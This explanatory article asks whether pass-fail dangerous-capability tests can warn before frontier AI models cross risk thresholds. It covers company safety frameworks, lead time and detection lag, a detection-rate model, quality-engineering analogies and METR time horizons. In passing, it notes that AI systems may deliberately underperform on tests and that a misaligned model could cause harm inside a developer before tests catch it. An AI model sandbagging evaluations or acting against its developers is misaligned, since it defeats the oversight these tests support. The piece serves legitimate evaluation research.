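# Can pass-fail tests warn before an AI system reaches a dangerous capability level?

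## Acceptance tests, capability thresholds and the time needed to respond

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test new models for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Many of these tests report only whether the model shows the ability. If it does, the company's policy usually calls for stronger safeguards, and sometimes for a halt. Critics object that such a test can detect a dangerous ability only once it exists, whereas analysts could extrapolate from a graded measure of how much of the ability a model shows and so get notice beforehand. How much that matters depends largely on how long the safeguards take to put in place.

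### What an acceptance test is

Engineers have long used acceptance tests, which check a product against a stated requirement and return one of two verdicts. The go/no-go gauge is a simple example. Suppose a drawing calls for a hole between 20.00 and 20.02 millimetres wide, so that a shaft can turn in it without rattling. The inspector uses a steel plug with one end 20.00 millimetres across and the other 20.02. The requirement is the range on the drawing, and the criterion is that the thinner end slides into the hole and the thicker end does not. The verdict is accept or reject, so the inspector does not learn the hole's exact width.

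This kind of check is attractive for AI because its verdict needs no claim about a hidden quantity. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper of practical advice from people who build AI evaluations, notes that researchers can only estimate a model's true abilities indirectly, through evaluations and expert judgement. A score for "hacking ability" therefore depends on a theory linking the score to the ability, and people can reasonably dispute that theory. Establishing whether a model broke into a particular test network under listed conditions takes far fewer assumptions, so two auditors can agree on the result even if they disagree about what hacking ability is.

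The comparison makes AI tests look better than they are in one respect, though. The gauge's criterion is nearly the same thing as the requirement, whereas an AI test's criterion is only a proxy for it. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test for vulnerability research, the search for unknown security flaws in software. The model receives code with a flaw in it and succeeds if it exploits the flaw and submits a hidden piece of text, a format that security competitions call a capture-the-flag challenge. If that code was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory. If the model can search the internet, it may find somebody else's account of the flaw. Cutting off the internet prevents this, but the test then no longer reflects what a real attacker could do. So even when it is clear whether the model passed, it can be unclear what the result implies about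 the danger.

"Pass" and "fail" are confusing here because a model that succeeds at a dangerous task fails the safety check. Below, a model *clears* a safety check when it does not show the dangerous capability and *trips* it when it does.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, through prompting, tools, extra training or more computation. If elicitation is weak, a model may pass a test and still have the dangerous capability the test was meant to detect. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its own evaluations had lacked techniques as basic as prompting the model to reason step by step.

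### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which a developer or regulator considers stronger safeguards, or a halt, necessary. Gekker and colleagues describe it as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and makes a particular threat more likely to materialise. They say a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond closely to the threat, and that experts looking at the results should be able to agree whether the model is over it. They stress the last requirement because they think people should argue about where the line lies while they design the test, not when they have to make a decision about a finished model.

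The thresholds in use are looser than that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording on cyberattacks from the main companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for handling severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, among other routes, it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) has a single level, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

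OpenAI defines its High level by what the model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its level by what would happen in the world as a result. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. A test can come fairly close to showing whether a model meets OpenAI's definition. Applying Google DeepMind's also requires estimating how many attackers there are, what they could do without the model, and how widely the company will release it.

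Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, sets capability thresholds for weapons and automated research. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category in version 3.0, having earlier left the threshold undetermined. The weapons threshold covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. The research threshold covers systems that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will determine whether models have passed these thresholds.

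These texts keep changing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its model Astra had come near the Critical level for cyberattacks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, stated that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared standards at the start of December. Under these standards, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. OpenAI's leaders would base the limits on perplexity, a graded measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist reportedly acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques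 such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### What a crossing sets off

The basic scheme is an if-then rule. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) grade twelve companies' frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and set out the strict form of the rule. If an indicator of risk reaches a set level, an indicator of the safeguards must reach a matching level. If the company cannot get the safeguards to that level, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

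In practice, policies are less consistent. Anterola and colleagues cite a survey of twelve published policies, conducted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 18% of the available marks. Among other things, they criticized companies for using phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as large as a pause.

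Anthropic has loosened its if-then rule over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following the recommendations on its own. For the automated-research threshold, its plans include ambitious security projects and logging all critical AI development work. The industry-wide recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that even top-tier states will not become much more able to cause catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

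In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI says it now believes that its model Astra reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, its top category. OpenAI had earlier judged that Astra might reach this level, and then gathered more evidence through further evaluations. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI already had the model when it first suspected that it might be Critical.

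### Three things that people call pass-fail

"Pass-fail test" can refer to the outcome of a single task, the verdict of a whole test, or the decision rule that a developer attaches to that verdict, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

Suppose a test consists of forty capture-the-flag challenges, and its designers set the threshold at twenty solved. The outcome of each challenge is whether the model submits the hidden text. The verdict of the whole test depends on whether the model reaches the threshold, so a model that solves thirteen challenges passes and one that solves twenty-three fails. A decision rule then determines whether the developer releases the model, restricts it or stops work, and this rule can have more than two outcomes. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to ask at the start whether their output will go to experts who weigh it with other evidence, or straight to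 a decision maker as a verdict with no further scrutiny.

A spring 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had an unusually explicit decision rule. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for the existing safeguards to be appropriate. It could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold if the next set of safeguards was in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. Applying the first condition requires an estimate of how far the model is from the thresholds. A pass-fail result alone does not provide that estimate, so evaluators have to base it on something else, such as the number of tasks solved or expert judgement.

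The complaint that pass-fail tests warn too late applies to the verdict on the whole test and to the decision rule. Scoring single tasks as pass or fail does not cause this problem, because a total such as thirteen tasks passed out of forty is already a graded measure. METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that a model completes with a stated probability, are also estimated from pass-fail results on single tasks.

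### Lead time, detection lag and response time

Here, the crossing is the moment when a developer first has a model with the dangerous capability, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The alarm is the moment when the developer concludes, from a test or otherwise, that it must act. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the crossing. It is zero if the two coincide and negative if the alarm comes later, in which case the delay from crossing to alarm is the detection lag. Response time is how long the developer needs after the alarm to put the required safeguards in place.

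If $L$ is the lead time and $R$ the response time, then the period $G$ during which the capability exists without its safeguards is

$$G = \max(0,\; R - L).$$

With a response time of eight months, the timeline looks like this:

| When the alarm sounds | Lead time (months) | When the safeguards are ready | Months without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months before the crossing | 10 | Two months before the crossing | 0 |
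| Three months before the crossing | 3 | Five months after | 5 |
| At the crossing | 0 | Eight months after | 8 |
| Four months after the crossing | −4 (a detection lag of 4) | Twelve months after | 12 |

The third row is the important one. Even if an alarm sounds exactly when the model reaches the dangerous level, with no error or delay, the gap is still as long as the whole response time. Only a quicker response or an earlier alarm, such as one set some distance below the dangerous level, can shorten it. Keeping the model unreleased in the meantime makes the gap less dangerous, but the company's staff may still be using the model and a thief could still copy it.

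The eight-month figure is invented but probably reasonable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 February 2026 the company set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) that would match or exceed what all the participants in its public reward programme could find together. It completed the goal on 6 October, about seven and a half months later and ahead of its target of 1 January 2027. This was a single project to develop a way of testing existing safeguards, and Anthropic had warned that progress might be hard to predict. A full set of new safeguards could take longer, although teams can work in parallel and start before any alarm. However, Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to "developing" mitigations instead of specifying them in advance, which moves work from before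 the alarm to after it.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping each capability threshold to a measurable score on a suite of dangerous-capability tasks. To allow for lead time, it also proposes preparing mitigations on a timescale based on forecasts of when models will reach the threshold. The test therefore has to support the claim that today's model is too weak to need safeguards and give some indication of when that will stop being true.

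Detection lag is harder to document because measuring it requires knowing when a model crossed the threshold. The closest thing to a real case comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. If so, sixteen weeks passed before an outside reviewer publicly raised the possibility. METR made this judgement in hindsight, with extensive non-public data.

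*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days after that review, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In an assessment dated the day before the filing, it had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

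## Why a pass-fail test set at the dangerous level gives no advance warning

A pass-fail test set at the dangerous level can show that a model has reached that level, but not that it is about to. Such a test therefore could not have supported Anthropic's forward-looking determination about AI-accelerated research. Most of the dispute over this argument is about whether its premises fit the tests developers run.

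### The argument

1. The criterion sits at the dangerous level, so a model trips the test only if it has the dangerous capability.
2. The verdict carries no distance. A model far below the criterion and a model just below it both clear.
3. Safeguards take time to put in place.
4. The developer starts work on the safeguards when the test trips, and not before.
5. The safeguards have to be ready by the time the capability first exists.

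A pass-fail test set at the dangerous level cannot warn the developer early enough, so the developer will have the capability without its safeguards for at least as long as it takes to put them in place.

In the notation used earlier, premise 1 means that the lead time $L$ cannot be above zero, because the alarm never comes before the crossing. Premise 4 means that no other alarm gets the work started. Since the response time $R$ is above zero, the gap is

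$$G = R - L \ge R.$$

The argument needs premise 2 because a developer that could read the remaining distance from a series of clears could estimate when the crossing would come and start building safeguards early, even with the criterion at the dangerous level. It also needs premises 4 and 5. A developer could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion if it starts building safeguards for some reason other than the test, or if it can safely go a few months with an unprotected model.

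Premise 1 follows from how Gekker and colleagues define a threshold, since evaluators who build a test to match that definition will set its criterion at the dangerous level. The premise is still an idealisation, because an AI test uses a proxy task. If the proxy is easier than the real attack, models will meet the criterion before they reach the dangerous level, and the developer will get some notice by accident. If the proxy is harder, or the elicitation is weak, models will meet the criterion only after they have passed that level.

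### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. A developer's best model now manages 6-hour tasks, and that length doubles every 4 months. After $t$ months the best model manages

$$h(t) = 6 \cdot 2^{t/4}$$

hours. This reaches 40 when $t = 4\log_2(40/6)$, which is about 10.9 months. Every three months the developer checks whether its best model can do the 40-hour tasks. A second developer runs the same checks, but its best model has stalled at 6 hours.

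| Month | Growing model (hours) | Verdict | Stalled model (hours) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | clear | 6 | clear |
| 3 | 10.1 | clear | 6 | clear |
| 6 | 17.0 | clear | 6 | clear |
| 9 | 28.5 | clear | 6 | clear |
| 12 | 48.0 | trip | 6 | clear |

The two records are identical until month 12. At month 9 the first developer is less than two months from the dangerous level and the second is making no progress, but someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell them apart. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Steady doubling and a complete stall are both certain to produce four clears, so the four clears give no reason to favour either.

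The clears carry some information, since they rule out every path that would have crossed already, but they can mislead about what comes next. Suppose the first developer initially thinks the crossing is equally likely at any time in the next 24 months, so the expected date is month 12. Four clears eliminate the first nine months and move the expected date to month 16.5. The forecast is now four and a half months later, even though the crossing is less than two months away. The second developer, starting from the same belief, would arrive at the same forecast, because the forecast for the months after the ninth depends entirely on the initial guess of 24 months.

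With the eight-month response time from the earlier example, the first developer gets the alarm at month 12 and has its safeguards at month 20. By then the capability has existed without them for about nine months. One of those months comes from the quarterly schedule, and daily checks would remove it. The other eight are the response time, which starts only after the capability exists because the criterion is set at the dangerous level. Weak elicitation would add to the delay. If the testers bring out only half the task length that the model could manage with better prompting and tools, the alarm does not come until month 15, when the true task length is 81 hours.

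Suppose the developer measures the task length instead of only checking whether it has reached 40 hours. At month 3 the developer has two readings, 6 and 10.1 hours, which imply that the task length doubles every 4 months and will reach 40 hours at month 10.9. If work on the safeguards starts immediately, they are ready at month 11, a day or two later.

Real readings contain errors, and a forecast from two points is unreliable. If the month-3 reading had come out at 8.5 hours, the implied crossing would be at month 16, and the developer might reasonably decide to wait. The month-6 reading of 17 hours would then show that the crossing was less than six months off. Starting at month 6 leaves a gap of about three months, which is bad but much better than nine. Choosing the wrong trend can cause larger errors. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), fitting only the data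 from 2024 and 2025 brought the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. A graded measure can therefore give a badly wrong forecast, but unlike a pass-fail record, it provides later readings that can correct the forecast before the crossing.

### A mathematical model of late detection

The example has one test that never errs, but *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of imperfect tests. It places every test on a single scale of danger, $y$, so that a test at level 7 looks for a more severe capability than a test at level 3. The AI system's true level, $y_t$, rises over time, and nobody observes it. Tests above the true level never trip, and tests below it trip some of the time. The evaluators' estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which any test has tripped.

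How good the estimate is depends on the test sensitivity $r(y)$, which is high where evaluators have many good tests and low where they have few. The estimate ends up at or below some level $y$ only if every test between $y$ and the true level misses. Cut that stretch into thin strips of width $du$. The tests in a strip at level $u$ all miss with probability of about $1 - r(u)\,du$, which for a thin strip is the same as $e^{-r(u)\,du}$. Multiplying the strips together gives the distribution function of the estimate:

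$$F(y) = \Pr(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

Call the dangerous level $y^*$. Once the true level is above it, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is

$$1 - F(y^*) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

Before the crossing, this chance is zero, because only a test at or above $y^*$ can reveal that a system has reached $y^*$, and by assumption any test above the system's true level clears. The paper rightly describes this result as trivial. It restates premise 1 as an equation, so nobody should cite it as a finding about real tests. The formula also shows that the chance is still zero at the exact moment of crossing, when the integral covers no distance. The chance climbs only as the system moves further past the threshold and more tests come within its reach. With imperfect tests, the alarm therefore always comes late, and the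 remaining question is by how much.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and a danger level that rises by 1 in each time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When the tests detect the crossing, the expected lag is 0.5 steps with the sensitive set and 1.5 steps with the weaker one. Just under 10% of the time, the weaker set has still not detected the crossing when the danger level reaches the top of the scale. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger reproduce these figures. In the running example, if one step stands for one doubling of the task length, the lags add about two months and six months to the response time.

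In the second illustration, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 for both sets, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to write harder tests. The sensitive set still misses the crossing only about 10% of the time, but the weaker set misses it 40% of the time. For the weaker set, one unit of danger at sensitivity 0.5 and four units at 0.1 add up to 0.9, and $e^{-0.9}$ is about 0.41. Its expected lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but this is not an improvement. The average includes only detected crossings, and the tests now miss many that they would have detected late.

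Tests above the threshold therefore matter more than one might expect. A developer that stops after building a good test at the dangerous level can detect the crossing only within a narrow range of capability. If its tests miss the system there, it has little else that could catch it later.

Not all the tests should go above the threshold. When Bova and colleagues reverse the sensitivities, so that testing is thin up to level 6 and better beyond it, the expected lag grows by about one step because the system passes from 5 to 6 almost unobserved. The evaluators also know very little about the system's level before it crosses the threshold. Bova and colleagues warn that people who see no sign that the system is approaching the threshold may mistake this for safety and invest too little in tests, or even encourage faster progress.

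The mathematical model supports the critics' proposal as well as their complaint. A ladder of pass-fail tests at many levels gives a graded measure, because the highest level tripped rises as the system improves. When the sensitivity is a constant $k$, the estimate settles at about $1/k$ below the true level, which is half a unit for the sensitive set and two units for the weaker one. Evaluators who extend the estimate's trend to the threshold will therefore predict the crossing too late. This bias is in the dangerous direction, but they have a forecast before the crossing and could correct it if they knew the sensitivity. If every test is at level 5 or above, there is no trend to extend. Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators with a fixed budget divide it between tests of more severe dangers and tests close to the current estimated frontier.

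They also give reasons to expect less testing at high capability levels. In one of their simulations, competition leads developers to cut spending on new tests as AI systems become more capable and more profitable. Early spending pays for tests of capabilities the systems don't yet have, so the estimate at first gets closer to the truth. Then the systems advance beyond what the tests cover, and the estimate develops a large error just past the threshold. Accurate early estimates could therefore make people overconfident just as the systems become dangerous. Other reasons are that AI systems may deliberately underperform on tests, and staff may dismiss the first warnings as false alarms because a deadline is near.

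The paper makes strong assumptions and acknowledges that they are unlikely to hold in practice. It assumes no false positives, meaning that no test ever trips on a system that lacks the capability. If tests could trip falsely, the estimate could exceed the true level and an alarm could come before the crossing, though only by mistake. The paper also assumes that a single dimension captures danger and, in its simulations, that results carry over from one system to the next. It notes that sensitivities are hard to infer from real evaluations and that a full case study was beyond its scope. The lags of 0.5 and 1.5 steps and the 40% chance of a miss therefore describe invented settings, and they show the direction of the effects but not their size at any company. The finding that no alarm comes before the crossing is more robust, because it depends only on the absence of false positives and not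 on the sensitivities.

### Counting defects and measuring them

Quality engineers have long had to choose between a pass-fail result and a measurement. They often cannot inspect everything they make. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but untested bullets might have malfunctioned in battle. So inspectors test a random sample and use the result to accept or reject the whole batch, or lot.

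In sampling by attributes, an inspector records only whether each item meets the specification and counts the items that do not. In sampling by variables, the inspector measures each item and uses the measured values.

*Variables Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, compares pass-fail inspection with measurement for a buyer who wants to accept a lot with 1% defective items 95% of the time, and a lot with 4.6% defective items only 10% of the time. With pass-fail inspection, the buyer has to inspect 172 items and accept the lot if no more than 4 are defective. With measurement, 21 items give about the same protection if the buyer already knows how much items vary, and 63 if the buyer has to estimate the variation from the sample. The chapter concludes that measuring is worthwhile unless it costs more than about eight times (172/21) as much per item as pass-fail inspection.

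Classifying items as pass or fail can take less effort than measuring them because it doesn't record how far each item is from the limit. Suppose a specification says that bags of granulated material must contain no particle smaller than 10 units. An inspector who only classifies bags would pass both a bag whose smallest particle measures 10.1 units and one whose smallest measures 14. An inspector who measures the particles would know that the first bag nearly failed.

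In a second example from the same chapter, a soft-drink company needs bottles that withstand a pressure of 225 pounds per square inch. It bursts 42 of them and finds an average strength of 255, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. The average is therefore 2.0 standard deviations above the limit. The sampling plan requires more than 1.905, so the company accepts the lot. To extend the example with invented figures, suppose the previous lot averaged 260 and the one before it 265. A buyer with the measurements can see that the next lot will probably average about 250 and fail. A buyer who had only counted weak bottles would have seen little sign of the decline. By the chapter's estimate, about 2% of the bottles are defective, which means roughly one weak bottle in a sample of 42, and a count that moves between zero and one does not reliably show a trend.

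The American Society for Quality's *Attribute & Variable Sampling Plans and Inspection Procedures* also distinguishes attributes plans, which either accept or reject a lot, from variables plans, which also show how close the process is to the specification limit. According to the guide, variables plans require more skill and usually more expensive gauges, each characteristic needs a separate plan, and the standard plans assume that the measurements follow a normal distribution. The textbook chapter adds that measurement errors must be small compared with the specification limits, or the plan will accept and reject the wrong lots.

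All of these drawbacks have counterparts in AI testing, and some are worse. A developer worried about both cyberattacks and biological weapons needs two graded measures, each based on its own disputable theory. The developer can't check the error of either measure against a reference, as an engineer can with a micrometer. People who prefer pass-fail tests because they require few assumptions have a fair point.

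Defenders of pass-fail tests can also reply that an acceptance test is not meant to forecast. NIST stresses that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. A test that correctly clears today's model has done this job. Problems arise when a developer treats a series of such results as evidence about next year's model, or fails to prepare because it has no other evidence about that model.

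### Forecasting wear

Engineers who do need to forecast use a different method. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, explain it with a car tyre. The tread gets thinner with use, and below a certain depth the tyre is no longer safe. An engineer could wait for tyres to reach that point and record when they did. Alternatively the engineer could measure the tread at intervals and estimate when it will cross the limit. With $D(t)$ for the accumulated wear and $D_0$ for the limit, the failure time is

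$$T = \min\{t : D(t) \ge D_0\}.$$

In the AI case, the task length $h(t)$ corresponds to the wear and 40 hours to the limit. A pass-fail test at the dangerous level is like recording only failures, and a graded measure is like measuring the tread.

One of Clark and colleagues' datasets follows 15 lasers of a kind used in telecommunications. As a laser ages, it needs more current to give the same light. Engineers count it as failed when the current has risen by 10%, but they can see the current rising long before that. Clark and colleagues say that such measurements give earlier and often more informative insight into a product's life than failure times alone, especially when failures are rare or costly to observe. *Accelerated Degradation Tests*, an earlier paper, explains that very reliable components may produce few or no failures in the time available for a test, so failure times give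 hardly any information about how long the components will last. Similarly, if every pass-fail test for a catastrophic capability has found that an AI system lacks it, the results give hardly any information about how close the system is to having it.

The comparison makes the graded approach look stronger than it is for AI, though, for two reasons. First, engineers can test many lasers of the same kind and use the first failures to predict the rest. There is only one history of AI progress, and we want to locate the dangerous level before a system passes it. Second, engineers choose the shape of the wear curve partly from physical knowledge of the mechanism. The laser paths are close to straight lines, while an epoxy coating weathering outdoors follows a curve. No comparable theory implies that task length must keep doubling.

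Clark and colleagues caution that the choice of failure limit strongly affects the predicted failure times, but this matters less when growth is fast. In the running example, the crossing comes at month 7 if the danger begins at 20 hours instead of 40, and at month 15 if it begins at 80 hours. A twofold error in the threshold moves the date by one doubling time, which is four months. That is still a serious error for a developer with an eight-month response time, but smaller than the gap the pass-fail test leaves.

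### Who holds the view

Google DeepMind has most directly stated the preference for graded tests. Shah and colleagues write that evaluations should ideally capture gradual improvements "rather than through a binary pass-fail approach". They suggest defining milestones within a long task, so that a model which completes four of an attack's ten steps scores differently from one that completes none. They present this as an ideal, in one sentence of a long paper, and do not argue for it at length. In the same passage they explain why it is hard to establish that a model has reached a threshold. Thresholds can be abstract, and ethics or cost can prevent developers from running a test from start to finish, so they test a stand-in. Developers also cannot test constantly, and here Shah and colleagues accept a pass-fail condition, provided that it sits some way below the threshold. Their objection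 is best read more as a preference about how to measure than as a rejection of thresholds or verdicts.

METR presents its time horizons, which measure models by task length, as a way to make benchmarks more useful for forecasting. One measure can cover both weak and strong models, so it provides a long record from which to extrapolate. According to Bova and colleagues, METR has said that it aims to track capabilities more continuously, not only to detect particular milestones.

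*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) is more pessimistic, and argues that better measurement will not solve the problem because evaluations cannot robustly forecast what future models will be able to do. On this view, pass-fail tests are no worse than the alternatives, since none of them forecasts reliably. The paper considers this a more serious problem for misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, than for misuse by people. Thorough tests could catch a capability that people might misuse, even when it appears suddenly. The likely reason misalignment is harder is that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any test detected the danger. Premise 5, that the safeguards must be ready as soon as the capability exists, is therefore much stronger for misalignment than for misuse.

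### Which premise each reply denies

- Combining the results of many tasks into a graded scale denies premise 2, that the verdict carries no distance.
- Setting the alarm below the dangerous level denies premise 1, that the criterion sits at that level, and a framework quoted by Stelling and colleagues does this with "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next risk assessment.
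- Testing for precursor skills also denies premise 1, by putting the criterion on a different ability that the developer hopes will appear earlier.
- Testing more often denies none of the premises, since it shortens only the detection lag, which was one month of the nine in the running example.
- Holding a model back until its safeguards are ready denies premise 5, that they must be in place when the capability first exists.
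- Forecasting from other evidence, such as computing power or the general rate of progress, denies premise 4, that the developer starts work only when the test trips.

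## How pass-fail results on many tasks can form a graded scale

A count such as thirteen hacking challenges solved out of forty is already a graded score, but it depends on which forty challenges the testers chose. If the testers know how hard each challenge is, they can use the same successes and failures to place the model on a scale of difficulty.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

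METR got most of these times by timing professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. Where METR had no usable human time, researchers estimated one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the lengths in the current set of 228 tasks are such estimates.

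Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a finer score, such as how fast the model made a piece of code run, METR sets a cut-off based on human performance and records only whether the model reached it. The overall measure is still graded, even though METR discards the finer scores on single tasks.

It does this by fitting a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

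$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

The quantity $\beta(\log h - \log t)$ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when the chance is 50%, which happens at $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ follows from the same two numbers, as METR (2026) shows in a March note on its modelling choices:

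$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

By this method, GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The 110 minutes is how long people take on tasks that o3 completes half the time, though models usually finish much faster than people do.

The estimated horizon for any one model is imprecise. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of that error is common to all models, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

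The shape of the curve can also cause a model's score to fall when its results improve. When METR changed the record of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, to show success on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve, and for a strong model a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

### The curve behind a clear

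In the running example, the developer's best model manages 6-hour tasks and the danger begins at 40 hours. Take both figures as 50% horizons, and suppose that the log-odds fall by 1 with each doubling of task length:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log_2(6/t)}}.$$

An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39. The model has that chance on tasks about 2.3 hours long, which is 1.39 doublings shorter than 6 hours. A 40-hour task is 2.74 doublings longer than 6 hours, so the log-odds are −2.74 and the chance of success is about 6%.

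A safety check that requires 50% success at 40 hours reports only "clear". Here is what it hides as the horizon doubles every four months:

| Month | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (hours) | Success on 40-hour tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 6% | clear |
| 3 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12% | clear |
| 6 | 17.0 | 6.5 | 22% | clear |
| 9 | 28.5 | 10.9 | 38% | clear |
| 12 | 48.0 | 18.4 | 57% | trip |

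The log-odds of success on 40-hour tasks rise by 0.75 each quarter. A developer that recorded the success rates at months 0 and 3 could project that the rate would reach 50% at month 10.9, the same date projected from the task lengths.

Success rates near zero take many attempts to measure well, though. By the usual statistical measure, an attempt with a 50% chance of success gives about four times as much information about the model as one with a 6% chance, and 40-hour tasks also cost far more to write. Spreading tasks over many lengths solves this, because some will always be near the length where the model succeeds half the time.

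The curve in the example is also steeper than the real ones. Their 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so the log-odds fall by only about 0.6 per doubling of task length. At that slope, the 6-hour model in the example would complete 16% of its attempts at 40-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 1.2 hours.

Nothing about danger makes 50% the natural threshold either. An attacker with a 6% chance of success per attempt would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in eleven independent attempts. But a model's attempts at the same task are mostly not independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent runs would have produced unanimous results, all successes or all failures, in about 60% of the pairings of a model with a task, and they found unanimity in 83%. A 6% success rate on 40-hour tasks therefore probably means that the model can do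 a few of them fairly reliably and most of them hardly ever, so the danger depends on which tasks it can do.

### One scale for models and tasks

METR fixes the difficulty of each task in advance. People who design school exams usually have no such yardstick, so they estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together, from the answers alone. The statistical methods for doing this are called item response theory. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance that model $j$ succeeds on task $i$ is

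$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_j - b_i}}{1 + e^{\theta_j - b_i}},$$

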